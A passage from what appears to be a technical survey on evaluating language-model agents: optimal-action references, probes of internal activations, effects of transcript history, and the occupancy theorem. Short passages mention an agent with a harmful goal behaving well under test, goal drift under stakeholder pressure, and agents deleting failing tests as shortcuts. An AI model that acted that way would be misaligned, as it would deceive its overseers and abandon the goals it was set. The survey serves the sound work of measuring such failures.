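Counting states gives all three agents the same result. Per-action accuracy, calculated over runs as Arghal and colleagues do, ranks the always-careful agent first, but the agent that forces on its second move has a higher expected score. The always-careful agent makes its mistake in only a quarter of its runs, but that mistake has three times the regret.

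Both measures give a mistake with low regret the same weight as one with high regret. Counting states also gives a state the agent hardly ever reaches the same weight as the starting state. Weighting each state's regret by its occupancy, as in the coin-flipper's table of mistakes, avoids both problems. A small sample of runs may still miss the states where the most serious failures occur.

Ties cause a different problem when the evaluator accepts only one answer. If the goal in an open grid is six cells to the right and six cells down, there are 924 shortest routes. If an agent chooses at random between the two optimal directions, its moves will match a single reference route only about half of the time while both directions are optimal. Arghal and colleagues and Rakhsha and colleagues avoid this by accepting every optimal action. A reference with only one move per state can make a strong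 agent look mediocre. In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved nearly all of their customer-service tasks, although it made the reference policy's next move on only 55% to 61% of turns.

Agreement with optimal choices, like an exact score, depends on the chosen goal. A detour in a maze may be as good as the shortest route if the agent only has to arrive within the step limit. Arghal and colleagues asked for the shortest route in their prompt, so it was fair to compare the model's choices with that standard.

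### Which optimum to compare with

When some facts are hidden from the agent, an evaluator can choose among several definitions of the optimum. Vatsa and Eiers built a simulated coding task in which the agent can't see everything that affects the outcome. The part of the state it can see has 46 possible values. The simulation is small enough to calculate the expected time any policy would take.

| Way of choosing moves | Expected minutes per task |
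|---|---|
| A controller that sees the hidden facts | 18.82 |
| A controller that tracks the probabilities of the hidden facts | 27.9 |
| A solved table with one move for each visible state | 29.94 |
| Claude Opus 5, after reasoning about each move | 32.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with quick judgments | 32.96 |

Claude Opus 5.5 took 10% longer than the solved table, 18% longer than the controller that tracks probabilities, and 75% longer than the controller that sees the hidden facts. No real agent can match that last controller's time of 18.82 minutes, because no available move would reveal the rest of the hidden information. The model took 14 minutes longer, of which about 9 come from not knowing the hidden facts and the other 5 from worse decisions.

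Dynamic programming produced the solved table by treating the visible state as Markov, but hidden facts also affect what happens next, so the table isn't a true optimum either. The controller that tracks the probabilities of these facts does two minutes better than the table. An agent that used its history equally well would choose differently from the table in some states, and an evaluator who relied on the table would count the agent's better choices as mistakes.

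The two models agreed with the table in only 54% and 59% of states but took just 10% and 8% longer, so the agreement rates made their choices look much worse than they were.

A reference that handles hidden facts badly can perform worse than the agent. One controller that acted as if the most likely hidden facts were certain got stuck in loops and took 238.8 minutes on average.

Every language model in this experiment was a Claude model, and Claude also wrote the simulated task, including its probabilities, so the experiment's percentages may not apply to real coding work. It does show how using different references can change a verdict.

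### References for agents that explore

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's choices with a reference that depends only on what the agent has seen. The agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid and can see only the four neighbouring cells, but its prompt includes a record of the cells it has already seen. After each step, a planner finds the shortest route on this partial map, treating every unseen cell as free. This reference doesn't penalise the agent for walking towards a wall it hasn't seen. But the shortest route on the partial map isn't necessarily the best plan under uncertainty. A planner that accounted for how common walls are might choose a longer route with a lower risk of a dead end.

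*Disentangling* exploration from the use of its results is another option. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) does this by calculating the best return available from what the agent has discovered. If V\* is the best possible return, E the best return from the agent's discoveries and G its actual return, then

$$V^{*} - G = (V^{*} - E) + (E - G).$$

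The first bracket is the loss from poor exploration, which is large when the agent never finds a valuable option. The second is the loss from failing to use what the agent found, which is large when the agent finds a valuable option but ignores it.

Agents can also be compared with simple programs. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models did consistently worse than simple strategies that first explore and then use the best result. In a task to find the highest point of a landscape, Qwen2.5-7B often settled near a local peak and spent most of its remaining attempts there. Such a comparison shows that a better score was achievable with the same number of attempts, but not how far the model is from the optimum.

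*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents without choosing an optimal strategy. The agents search an unknown grid for tasks, some of which they can complete only after completing others. When both unexplored cells and unfinished tasks are available, many strategies are reasonable, and the best one depends on parts of the map that the agent hasn't seen. The paper therefore counts a move as an error only if no sensible strategy would include it.

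A move is an error if it doesn't bring the agent closer to any useful destination. This rule alone would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two unexplored areas, since every step brings it closer to one of them. A move is therefore also an error if, since the agent last made progress, it completes a new loop or uses the same cell or passage for at least the third time. For example, an agent that starts in the middle of a three-cell corridor and visits each end in turn makes its first error on its fourth move, when it enters the middle cell for the third time.

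Across 13 models, the rate of exploration errors, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success rates, while errors in using known information accounted for only 0.6%. The first result is partly due to the task, because an agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found. An agent that explores badly may also have few chances to misuse information. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded in every run, but Gemini continued to explore more in the second half of its runs, a difference that success rates alone would not reveal.

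### Lack of ability or lack of the goal

Researchers sometimes infer an agent's goal from how close its actions are to optimal. If an agent consistently takes the best actions for reaching a place, that place is probably its goal. But an agent can have the goal and still fail because it lacks the ability.

The always-careful agent in the repair sandbox makes a careful fix on its last move, and the evaluator cannot tell from that action whether the agent planned badly or wanted to avoid destroying the data. If only the score matters, the careful fix is a mistake, and the agent may not have realised that it had no moves left afterwards. But the careful fix is the right choice if the agent regards destroying the data as a loss of more than 1.5 points.

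One way to distinguish the two explanations is to change the task so that they predict different actions. The evaluator could back up the data and tell the agent. An agent that was protecting the data would then have a reason to force the last fix, while one that had miscounted its moves would probably remain careful. The useless key also helps to separate explanations. The model could clearly find its way to the goal, so its detours towards the key suggest that something other than difficulty affected its choices. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

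Another response is to give the agent more help and see whether it improves. Park and colleagues added a summary of visited cells, unexplored cells and available tasks to each prompt, all of which the agent could have worked out from its earlier observations. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its rate of exploration errors fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Its earlier failures were therefore mostly failures of record-keeping, not evidence that it lacked the goal. Arghal and colleagues also cite Tom Everitt and others, who judged an agent's pursuit of a goal relative to its measured abilities at the parts of the task. They found that goal pursuit and performance are measurably different in language models.

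A third approach tests whether the agent's actions are optimal given its own representation of the environment. Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the actions that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one. They interpret this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

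The evidence for this is mixed. The reconstructions omitted many walls, which makes an arbitrary step more likely to be optimal. Across all actions, the model's choices also matched the best route in the reconstructed maze less often (82.5%) than the best route in the real one (about 87%). If the reconstruction accurately captured the model's beliefs, the opposite would be more likely.

To look for the values of the available actions, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe on a planner's answers and tested it on new maps. The table shows how often the probe identified the best action in states where the model chose a worse one.

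| Model | Model wrong, probe right | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% of states | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% |

The models' activations thus contained enough information to identify the better action, even when the models didn't choose it. The probe also worked in states where a wall makes the direct route wrong, so it wasn't just favouring moves towards the goal. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information as a value. The researchers therefore altered the activations in the direction associated with better actions. This raised the smallest model's success rate on 100 new maps from 14% to 30%. The other two improved from 58% to 64% and from 59% to 68%, which are small changes for 100 maps.

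A similar gap appeared in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In about 40% to 44% of states, the models chose the worse product while the probe favoured the better one. The reference for which product was better came from 40 sampled continuations under the model's own policy, so it measures what would work best for that model, not for an optimal shopper.

Vatsa and Eiers found a comparable gap without examining the model's internals. When Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the outcome probabilities of each move and a solver chose the moves, the coding task took 29.94 minutes, the same as with the true probabilities. When the model chose the moves itself, the task took 32.96 minutes. Its estimates were therefore accurate enough to support better decisions than it made. "Lack of ability" can thus mean that a model lacks the relevant information, or that it has the information but doesn't use it to choose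 the right action.

Optimal behaviour doesn't show what an agent's goals are either. In the sandbox, the plan "careful, careful, forced" is optimal whenever the penalty for destroying the data is between 0 and 1.5 points, so an agent that follows it may care about the data a good deal or not at all. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent with a harmful goal may also act well during a test because this helps it later. They cite a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that an experimenter who can choose the environments could, in principle, identify an agent's goal from its behaviour. But the result assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment, and the language models in these experiments did not.

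## How history changes what a language-model agent does in the same state

In most of the maze experiments, the language model received a fresh prompt at every step. In ordinary use, the model's context (the text it receives) also includes the transcript so far or a summary of it, so the agent may act differently in the same state even if the environment is Markov.

The same words can also have different effects depending on where they appear to come from. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved wrong claims, word for word, from the model's own reasoning to messages from a user, a tool or a memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

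### The loud and the quiet error

Suppose that every failed careful fix in the repair sandbox prints an error message that is loud or quiet with equal probability. The message does not change the transition table, so the optimal value is still 0.95. An agent starts with a careful fix. After a loud error, it forces the next fix. Otherwise, it follows the best plan of careful, careful, forced.

The first fix works in half of the runs. A quarter of the runs continue after a loud error, where the forced fix works with probability 0.80. The remaining quarter continue after a quiet error, where the best plan is worth 0.90. The agent's expected score is

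$$0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.90 = 0.925,$$

and its probability of destroying the data is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.075.

An evaluator might instead query the agent once in each state with an empty context, as in the model-checking experiments. The agent then sees no loud error and follows the best plan throughout.

| | Queried with an empty context | Running with its transcript |
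|---|---|---|
| 3 moves left | Careful | Careful |
| 2 moves left | Careful | Forced after a loud error, careful after a quiet one |
| 1 move left | Forced | Forced |
| Expected score | 0.95 | 0.925 |
| Probability of destroying the data | 0.05 | 0.075 |

The figures in the middle column are exact, but they describe a different policy from the agent's. The agent's real risk of destroying the data is 1.5 times the reported risk. Repeating the queries wouldn't correct this, because an empty context never contains a loud error.

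Querying an agent without its history can also make it look worse than it is. An agent that works out a plan on its first move and then follows its own notes may do badly without them. The larger models that Rakhsha and colleagues tested, for instance, did worse without the earlier transcript.

A few complete runs are an easy way to check the memoryless test. According to that test, this agent never forces a fix with two moves left, but it does so in a quarter of its complete runs. Ten runs therefore have a 94% chance of including at least one example.

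### Behaviour that persists from one answer to the next

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured whether three kinds of behaviour persist in conversations: refusal, hallucination (giving false answers) and sycophancy (following the user's opinion instead of the facts). They generated 100 conversations for each combination of three open models and six datasets, and recorded whether each answer showed the behaviour. They then added two probabilities:

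$$\text{trace} = P(\text{present} \mid \text{present before}) + P(\text{absent} \mid \text{absent before}).$$

The trace is 1 if the previous answer makes no difference. Any excess over 1 is how much more likely the behaviour is after an answer that showed it than after one that didn't. The mean trace was 1.31, a difference of 31 percentage points. Refusal persisted most, with traces of 1.57 and 1.59 on its two datasets. The traces for sycophancy were 1.33 and 1.14, and those for hallucination were 1.13 and 1.12.

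Part of this persistence comes from the order of the questions. The researchers put similar questions next to each other in each conversation, and even a model with no memory would tend to refuse two similar requests in a row. When they shuffled the questions, the mean trace fell to 1.06. They interpret this as history having less influence when a conversation changes topic, but shuffling also separates similar questions, which could lower the trace by itself.

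A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B separates the two explanations better by comparing answers to the same question after different previous answers. The traces ranged from 1.03 to 1.20, with a mean of about 1.10. This mean may still overstate the usual effect, because the experiment included only questions that the model had answered both ways. History does affect the answers, but probably by less than 31 points.

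Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, changed the history directly. They used tasks in which a user reveals an instruction piece by piece over several messages. After each conversation, they replayed the user's messages with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, this raised the average score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

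Some individual conversations show larger effects than that small average. The researchers picked 237 conversations in which the model did worse than when given the whole instruction at once, and neutralised one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one edit improved the result, although most edits changed nothing. Since they tried about six edits per conversation, random variation between replays may account for some of the improvements.

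### Repeating earlier mistakes

An agent's transcript often includes its own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested whether these cause further mistakes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Each turn of their task requires only looking up a number in a list and adding it to a running total. The researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

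Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so a long history lowered accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate with long error-free histories, but errors still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

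Reasoning doesn't always give this protection. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two failed attempts, and told them to check each attempt before writing a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%. On a set of hard competition problems, one failed attempt reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%, but GPT-5's only from 89% to 88%. In an arithmetic puzzle, the new solutions also resembled the failed attempt in structure. Labelling the attempt as wrong didn't remove the effect.

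Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B in mazes without giving it a record of its earlier moves. Its accuracy there may therefore be a poor guide to how it would navigate with a transcript full of wrong turns.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found large effects in stronger models too. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same questions with and without a wrong answer in the conversation. The wrong answer lowered performance by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. In experiments on smaller models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. So a software agent that has tried the same broken repair five times may be more likely to try it again than one that has tried it once, even if the files are identical.

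### Feedback that made navigation worse

*Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (Yang, Leitner and Burke, 2025) tested whether an agent in an unfamiliar environment benefits from seeing what its earlier moves did. The tests used MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds where the agent has to reach a goal within 100 steps. The first prompt described only the task and the current state, and later prompts added more information in stages. The table shows the percentage of 100 episodes in which each model reached the goal in two grids without inner walls.

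| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, 5 × 5 | Llama 3.1 8B, 16 × 16 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 5 × 5 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 98 | 98 | 80 | 100 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 98 | 94 | 92 | 97 |
| With the effects of earlier moves | 96 | 64 | 0 | 82 |
| With rewards | 93 | 63 | 63 | 89 |
| With total reward so far | 95 | 79 | 61 | 99 |
| With the model's summary of its strategy | 33 | 0 | 88 | 69 |
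| *Random moves* | *44* | *11* | *44* | *11* |

The decline is uneven. Adding the total reward helped Llama in the larger grid, and Qwen did better in the small grid with all the feedback than with the state alone. The clearest damage came from Llama's summary of its own strategy. Adding only this summary to the basic prompt reduced Llama's success rate to 0% in both grids and in a third grid with a dividing wall, where Llama had succeeded in 31% of episodes with the basic prompt.

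The experiment covers two small models. The richer prompts were also longer, so it can't separate the effect of content from the effect of length. It does show that a model's score when given only the state can differ greatly from its score when also given feedback, and that the size and even the direction of the difference depend on the model.

### Longer memory and less cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate. Each gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had two copies of the same model play this game for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20B:

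| Visible past rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with cooperation | 47.4% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 36.2% | 23.4% | 12.3% | 20.6% |

Most of the fall in cooperation from 92.1% to 20.6% had happened by five visible rounds. This was an extreme case, since five of the other six models cooperated in at least 99.9% of rounds in the same game whenever they could see any history. Across the 28 combinations of seven models and four games, cooperation declined with longer memory in 18 and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten.

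Liu and colleagues used another game, the Trust Game, to separate the effect of the history's content from that of its length. They kept 80 rounds visible but replaced all but the last two with invented records of mutual cooperation. One model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, so length alone can't explain the collapse.

These results do not compare actions in the same state. Both players received the longer memory, so each also faced a different opponent. A record of defections is also evidence about how the other player will act, so responding to it need not be a mistake. The longer memory still hurt performance in the Trust Game, where Gemma 3 12B's average reward fell from 8.59 with two visible rounds to 5.19 with 80.

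Written reasoning often made the decline worse here. With 80 past rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the Trust Game when it answered directly, but in 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned first. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, reasoning helped models ignore old answers, which have no bearing on the next addition. Reasoning may instead give more weight to past defections, because they are relevant to the next round.

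### Drifting away from the goal

A long history can also change which goal an agent pursues. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured this over transcripts of more than 100,000 tokens and linked the drift to the agents' growing tendency to continue patterns already in the transcript.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The agent manages a simulated stock portfolio and is told to maximise profit, while stakeholders send messages pressing it to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal.

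The model that takes over receives both a portfolio and a transcript. In a related experiment, some models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. To measure how much of the drift comes from the transcript, an evaluator would have to give the model the same portfolio with a neutral history.

### Useful memory and harmful dependence

An agent is often right to use its history. If a quiet error in the sandbox guaranteed that the next careful fix would work, an agent with one move left should choose the careful fix after a quiet error, for an expected score of 1 instead of 0.8. The evaluator's state would then need to include the type of error, because it would help predict what happens next.

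Even when the state is complete, memory can help an imperfect agent find the best action, for instance because the agent doesn't have to work out its plan again. Memory does harm when it leads the agent to a worse action than it would otherwise have chosen, but not when it only changes which of two equally good routes the agent takes. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much the agent's choices change and how much worse, if at all, its actions become.

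### A matched-state test

To measure this, an evaluator keeps the environment state and the number of moves left fixed, and changes only the history:

1. Run the agent and save its transcript each time it has to act.
2. Choose two transcripts, h and h′, that lead to the same state s with the same number of moves left. To isolate one cause, make h′ by editing a single feature of h, such as the error message.
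3. Query the agent many times with each transcript and count its actions.
4. Compare the two sets of action probabilities, and convert the difference into regret.

A simple measure of the difference is the *total variation distance*:

$$D(h,h') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid h) - \pi(a \mid h')\big|.$$

It is 0 if the agent acts alike after both histories and 1 if it never chooses the same action. The expected regret of the agent's next action after h is

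$$R(h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\big[V^{*}(s) - Q^{*}(s,a)\big],$$

and R(h) − R(h′) is the immediate cost of having one history instead of the other. This cost can't exceed D(h, h′) times the largest regret of any action in that state.

Suppose a less consistent sandbox agent has two moves left and chooses a forced fix in 70 of 100 queries after a loud error, but in 20 of 100 after a quiet one. The distance between the two action distributions is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.06. A forced fix has a regret of 0.10 in this state, so the expected regrets are 0.07 and 0.02, a difference of 0.05. With one move left, the same shift would change expected regret by 0.15. Each history occurs in a quarter of runs that start with a careful fix, so these choices reduce the agent's expected score by 0.25 × 0.07 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.0225.

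The evaluator should also compare two batches of replies to the same transcript. If an agent is evenly divided between two actions, the share of replies choosing each action will differ between two batches of 100 by about 0.06 on average by chance alone.

The empty context can serve as one of the histories. This directly measures the error of memoryless querying in that state.

A known transition model makes this test much easier. The evaluator needs only the agent's next action, because the planner computes the value of what follows. In realistic tasks, even finding a matching pair is hard. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied web agents that try to use page elements that don't exist, and found that the valid and invalid actions could come from different pages, tasks and points in a run. Removing the valid element the agent had chosen made it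 invent one in only 38% of cases, and the run diverged within one step.

The test covers one decision, but a loud error may still affect the agent several moves later. To measure the whole effect, the evaluator has to continue the run from each history and add up the regrets.

### Length, unnatural histories and other confounds

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites evidence that models do worse with longer inputs, even when the extra text is only blank space. An evaluator who compares a long transcript with an empty one therefore can't separate the effect of the transcript's content from the effect of its length. A better control replaces the relevant passage with neutral text of the same length. Li and colleagues did this by repeating "Acknowledged" until it matched the length of each original reply. On the conversations where they tried both this and a short replacement,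 the short one raised scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068, so shortening the history can't explain the improvement.

An agent with a longer history also tends to have fewer steps left. In a 30-step task, an agent that has taken 20 steps has ten left, so an evaluator who compares early and late decisions may mistake a sensible response to the deadline for an effect of history.

Some tests give an agent a history it would never produce itself. On problems that a model always solved, Nam and colleagues presented a random number as the model's earlier wrong answer. This shows that the model can be misled, but not how often that happens in its own runs. The newer models that drifted after taking over from GPT-4o-mini had hardly drifted on their own histories. Their drift after a takeover matters to developers who hand unfinished work from one model to another, but much less to those who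 use a single model throughout.

The memoryless test gives the agent an empty context, which is itself an unnatural history. When the agent with loud and quiet errors has two moves left, its transcript always contains one failed fix, so the test queries it in a situation that never arises.

Edited histories can also contradict the state. If an agent deleted a file by mistake and an evaluator removes the mistake from the transcript, the file is still missing, but the agent has no record of why. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that editing only the transcript measures just the effect of what the agent reads. To measure the total effect of the mistake, an evaluator has to change the history and the state together, or restart from before the mistake.

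*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents that had to decide whether to move files that might be locked. When the researchers changed the history but kept the agent's latest reasoning, whether it moved the file changed in at most two of more than 100 pairs. When they replaced that reasoning with reasoning written for the other history, the action often changed. An evaluator who edits the history but keeps the old reasoning may therefore find almost no dependence on history, so the agent has to write new reasoning after each history.

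Continuing a run from a saved snapshot can introduce differences that the agent didn't cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this by replacing the language model with a fixed program in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. Snapshots that looked identical agreed with one another in all 24 states tested, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots hadn't saved the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem, so evaluators should also compare them with the original run, using an unedited history.

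## What can be computed without modelling the agent's memory

In a Markov environment, an evaluator can calculate an agent's expected score from a single set of action probabilities for each state, without knowing what the agent remembers or how it uses those memories. This works even for an agent that reacts to its transcript, although no such set fully describes that agent's behavior.

### The occupancy theorem

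The occupancy of a state and action (how often they occur together in an average run) counts an occurrence at step t as γᵗ if the task is discounted:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr{}_{\pi}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The agent's expected score is the sum of its occupancies, each multiplied by the expected reward for that state and action. Two agents with the same occupancies therefore have the same expected score, even if they make decisions differently.

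According to the *occupancy theorem*, every history-dependent policy with finite occupancies has a *memoryless counterpart* with exactly the same occupancies. The counterpart chooses action a in state s with probability

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d^{\pi}(s,a')},$$

which is the share of the agent's visits to s in which it takes action a. In states that the agent never reaches, the counterpart can do anything.

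One sandbox agent forces its second fix after a loud error and otherwise follows the best plan. Half of its runs reach the point where two moves remain, and it forces the fix in half of those.

| State | Occupancy of careful | Occupancy of forced | Counterpart's probability of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moves left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 moves left | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 move left | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |

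The occupancies give a score of 1.25 × 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.925, which is the agent's true expected score. Backward induction on the counterpart gives the same number, although the counterpart ignores the error messages and tosses a coin when it has two moves left. The counterpart also destroys the data with the same probability as the agent, 0.075.

### Why the counterpart matches

Every visit to a state is either the start of a run or an arrival from an earlier state. If μ(s′) is the probability that a run starts in s′, then

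$$\sum_{a'} d^{\pi}(s',a') = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, d^{\pi}(s,a).$$

This holds for any agent, because the Markov property makes the probability of arriving in a state depend only on the previous state and action. By the definition of the counterpart, d(s, a) equals the occupancy of s times π̄(a | s). Substituting this into the equation gives one linear equation per state, none of which involves the agent's memory. The counterpart's occupancies satisfy the same equations. These have only one solution when the discount factor is below 1, so the agent and its counterpart have the same occupancies.

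Derman and Strauch (1966) proved an early version, one time step at a time, in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*. Their memoryless rule may depend on the time as well as the state. At each step, it copies the agent's average action probabilities in each state at that time. If the rule and the agent have the same probability for every state-action pair at one step, the transition model gives them the same probability for every state at the next. Since the rule copies the agent's action probabilities there too, the state-action probabilities match again, and the same argument applies to each later step.

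A counterpart matches the agent at every step if its choices can depend on the time as well as the state, but only in total over a run if they depend on the state alone. This makes no difference in the usual sandbox, where the state includes the number of moves left. But suppose moves are unlimited, and an agent tries one careful fix, then a forced one if that fails. It makes one careful attempt and an average of half a forced attempt per run, so the counterpart that uses only the state forces with probability 1/3 at every move. Both repair the configuration with probability 0.9 and take 1.5 moves on average. The agent never needs more than two moves, but the counterpart is still working after two moves in one run out of nine. An evaluator who cares about a deadline therefore has to include the time in the state.

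*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2019) traces the proof of the version without a clock to a 1988 paper by Borkar. That proof covers the finite, discounted case, although *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) presented even that case as lacking a formal proof. A follow-up, *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (Laroche and Tachet Des Combes, 2023), acknowledges that textbooks had for decades reported the result for states and actions that can be listed.

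### When an occupancy is infinite

Laroche and colleagues require the occupancy to be *σ-finite*, which means that the evaluator can divide the states and actions into a finite or infinite list of groups, each with a finite total occupancy. With finitely many states and actions, every occupancy must be finite. Discounting guarantees this, because the occupancies add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. Without discounting, *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) proves the theorem for any agent whose expected number of steps before the task ends is finite.

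The theorem can fail for an agent that might never finish. Suppose the sandbox has no limit on moves and no discounting. With probability 0.5 the agent forces a fix on its first move, and otherwise it reads the log forever. It therefore repairs the configuration with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A memoryless agent that never attempts a fix has a repair probability of 0, while one that sometimes attempts a fix will eventually do so, which makes its repair probability at least 0.8. So no memoryless agent repairs the configuration with probability 0.4.

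A discount factor of 0.9 removes the problem. The occupancy is then 5.5 for the broken state and 0.5 for the forced fix, so the counterpart forces the fix with probability 1/11 at each move. Its discounted score is 0.4, the same as the agent's.

For tasks that never end, evaluators sometimes use the long-run share of time spent on each state and action instead. This share does not always exist. If an agent alternates between two actions in blocks, each ten times as long as the last, the first action's share of the time so far keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) therefore defines long-run occupancies only for policies whose shares converge.

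### The best score under a limit on failures

The theorem also lets an evaluator calculate the best score any agent could reach while keeping its expected number of failures within a limit. The evaluator treats the occupancies as unknowns and finds the values that give the highest score while satisfying the arrival equations, staying nonnegative, and keeping expected failures within the limit. These conditions are linear, so standard linear-programming software can solve the problem. The theorem guarantees that a history-dependent agent can't do better, because its occupancies satisfy the same conditions.

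Suppose the server's owner accepts at most a 2% chance of destroying the data. The always-careful agent stays within this limit and has a repair probability of 0.875. The best plan overall has a repair probability of 0.95 but a 5% chance of destroying the data. The best agent within the limit forces its last fix with probability 0.4, which gives a repair probability of 0.905 and exactly a 2% chance of destruction. An agent with a repair probability of 0.93 therefore exceeds the limit, even if no one has seen it destroy any data.

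Tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose between the two plans gives the same result. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove that, under mild conditions, an agent facing J such limits never needs to choose at random among more than J + 1 deterministic memoryless policies.

### Two shortcuts

Feinberg, Mandava and Shiryaev (2020) point out in *Sufficiency of Markov Policies for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* that most major performance criteria for MDPs, such as expected discounted cost, depend only on how often each state and action occurs. Evaluators of AI agents often ask other kinds of questions, such as whether an agent ever misbehaves during a run.

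Suppose an agent does two coding tasks in a run and can take a shortcut in each, such as deleting a failing test. It tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to take the shortcut in both tasks or in neither. The state records only which task the agent is on. The agent takes the shortcut in half of its visits to each state, so its memoryless counterpart tosses a new coin for each task.

| | Agent | Memoryless counterpart |
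|---|---|---|
| Average number of shortcuts | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Probability of two | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Probability of acting alike in both tasks | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the number of shortcuts | 1 | 0.5 |

The counterpart is more likely than the agent to take at least one shortcut, but less likely to take two. If the system could survive one deleted test but not two, an evaluator who relied on the counterpart would report half the true risk. The gap grows with the number of tasks. Over ten tasks, the agent takes at least one shortcut in half of its runs, while the counterpart does so in 99.9%.

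The error can also go the other way. An agent that always takes exactly one shortcut, in a task it picks at random, has the same occupancies, but its probability of taking at least one is 1. Occupancies alone therefore give only a range for this probability. If an agent has n opportunities and takes m shortcuts on average, the probability of at least one lies between m/n and the smaller of m and 1. For two tasks and an average of one shortcut, the range is 0.5 to 1, and these agents reach both ends.

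The counterpart gave the correct probability of destroying the data because destruction ends the run. If an event can happen at most once, its probability equals its expected number of occurrences. A model checker can therefore use the counterpart to compute how often an agent ends in each final state, but its results for events that can recur may be wrong for the real agent.

The same problem affects any measure that isn't a plain average of rewards. If the penalty is the square of the number of shortcuts, the agent's expected penalty is 2 and the counterpart's is 1.5. Squaring the average number of shortcuts would give 1 for both. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a measure applied to a limited number of runs can differ in this way from one applied to the average over infinitely many runs, and lists risk-averse learning among the areas affected.

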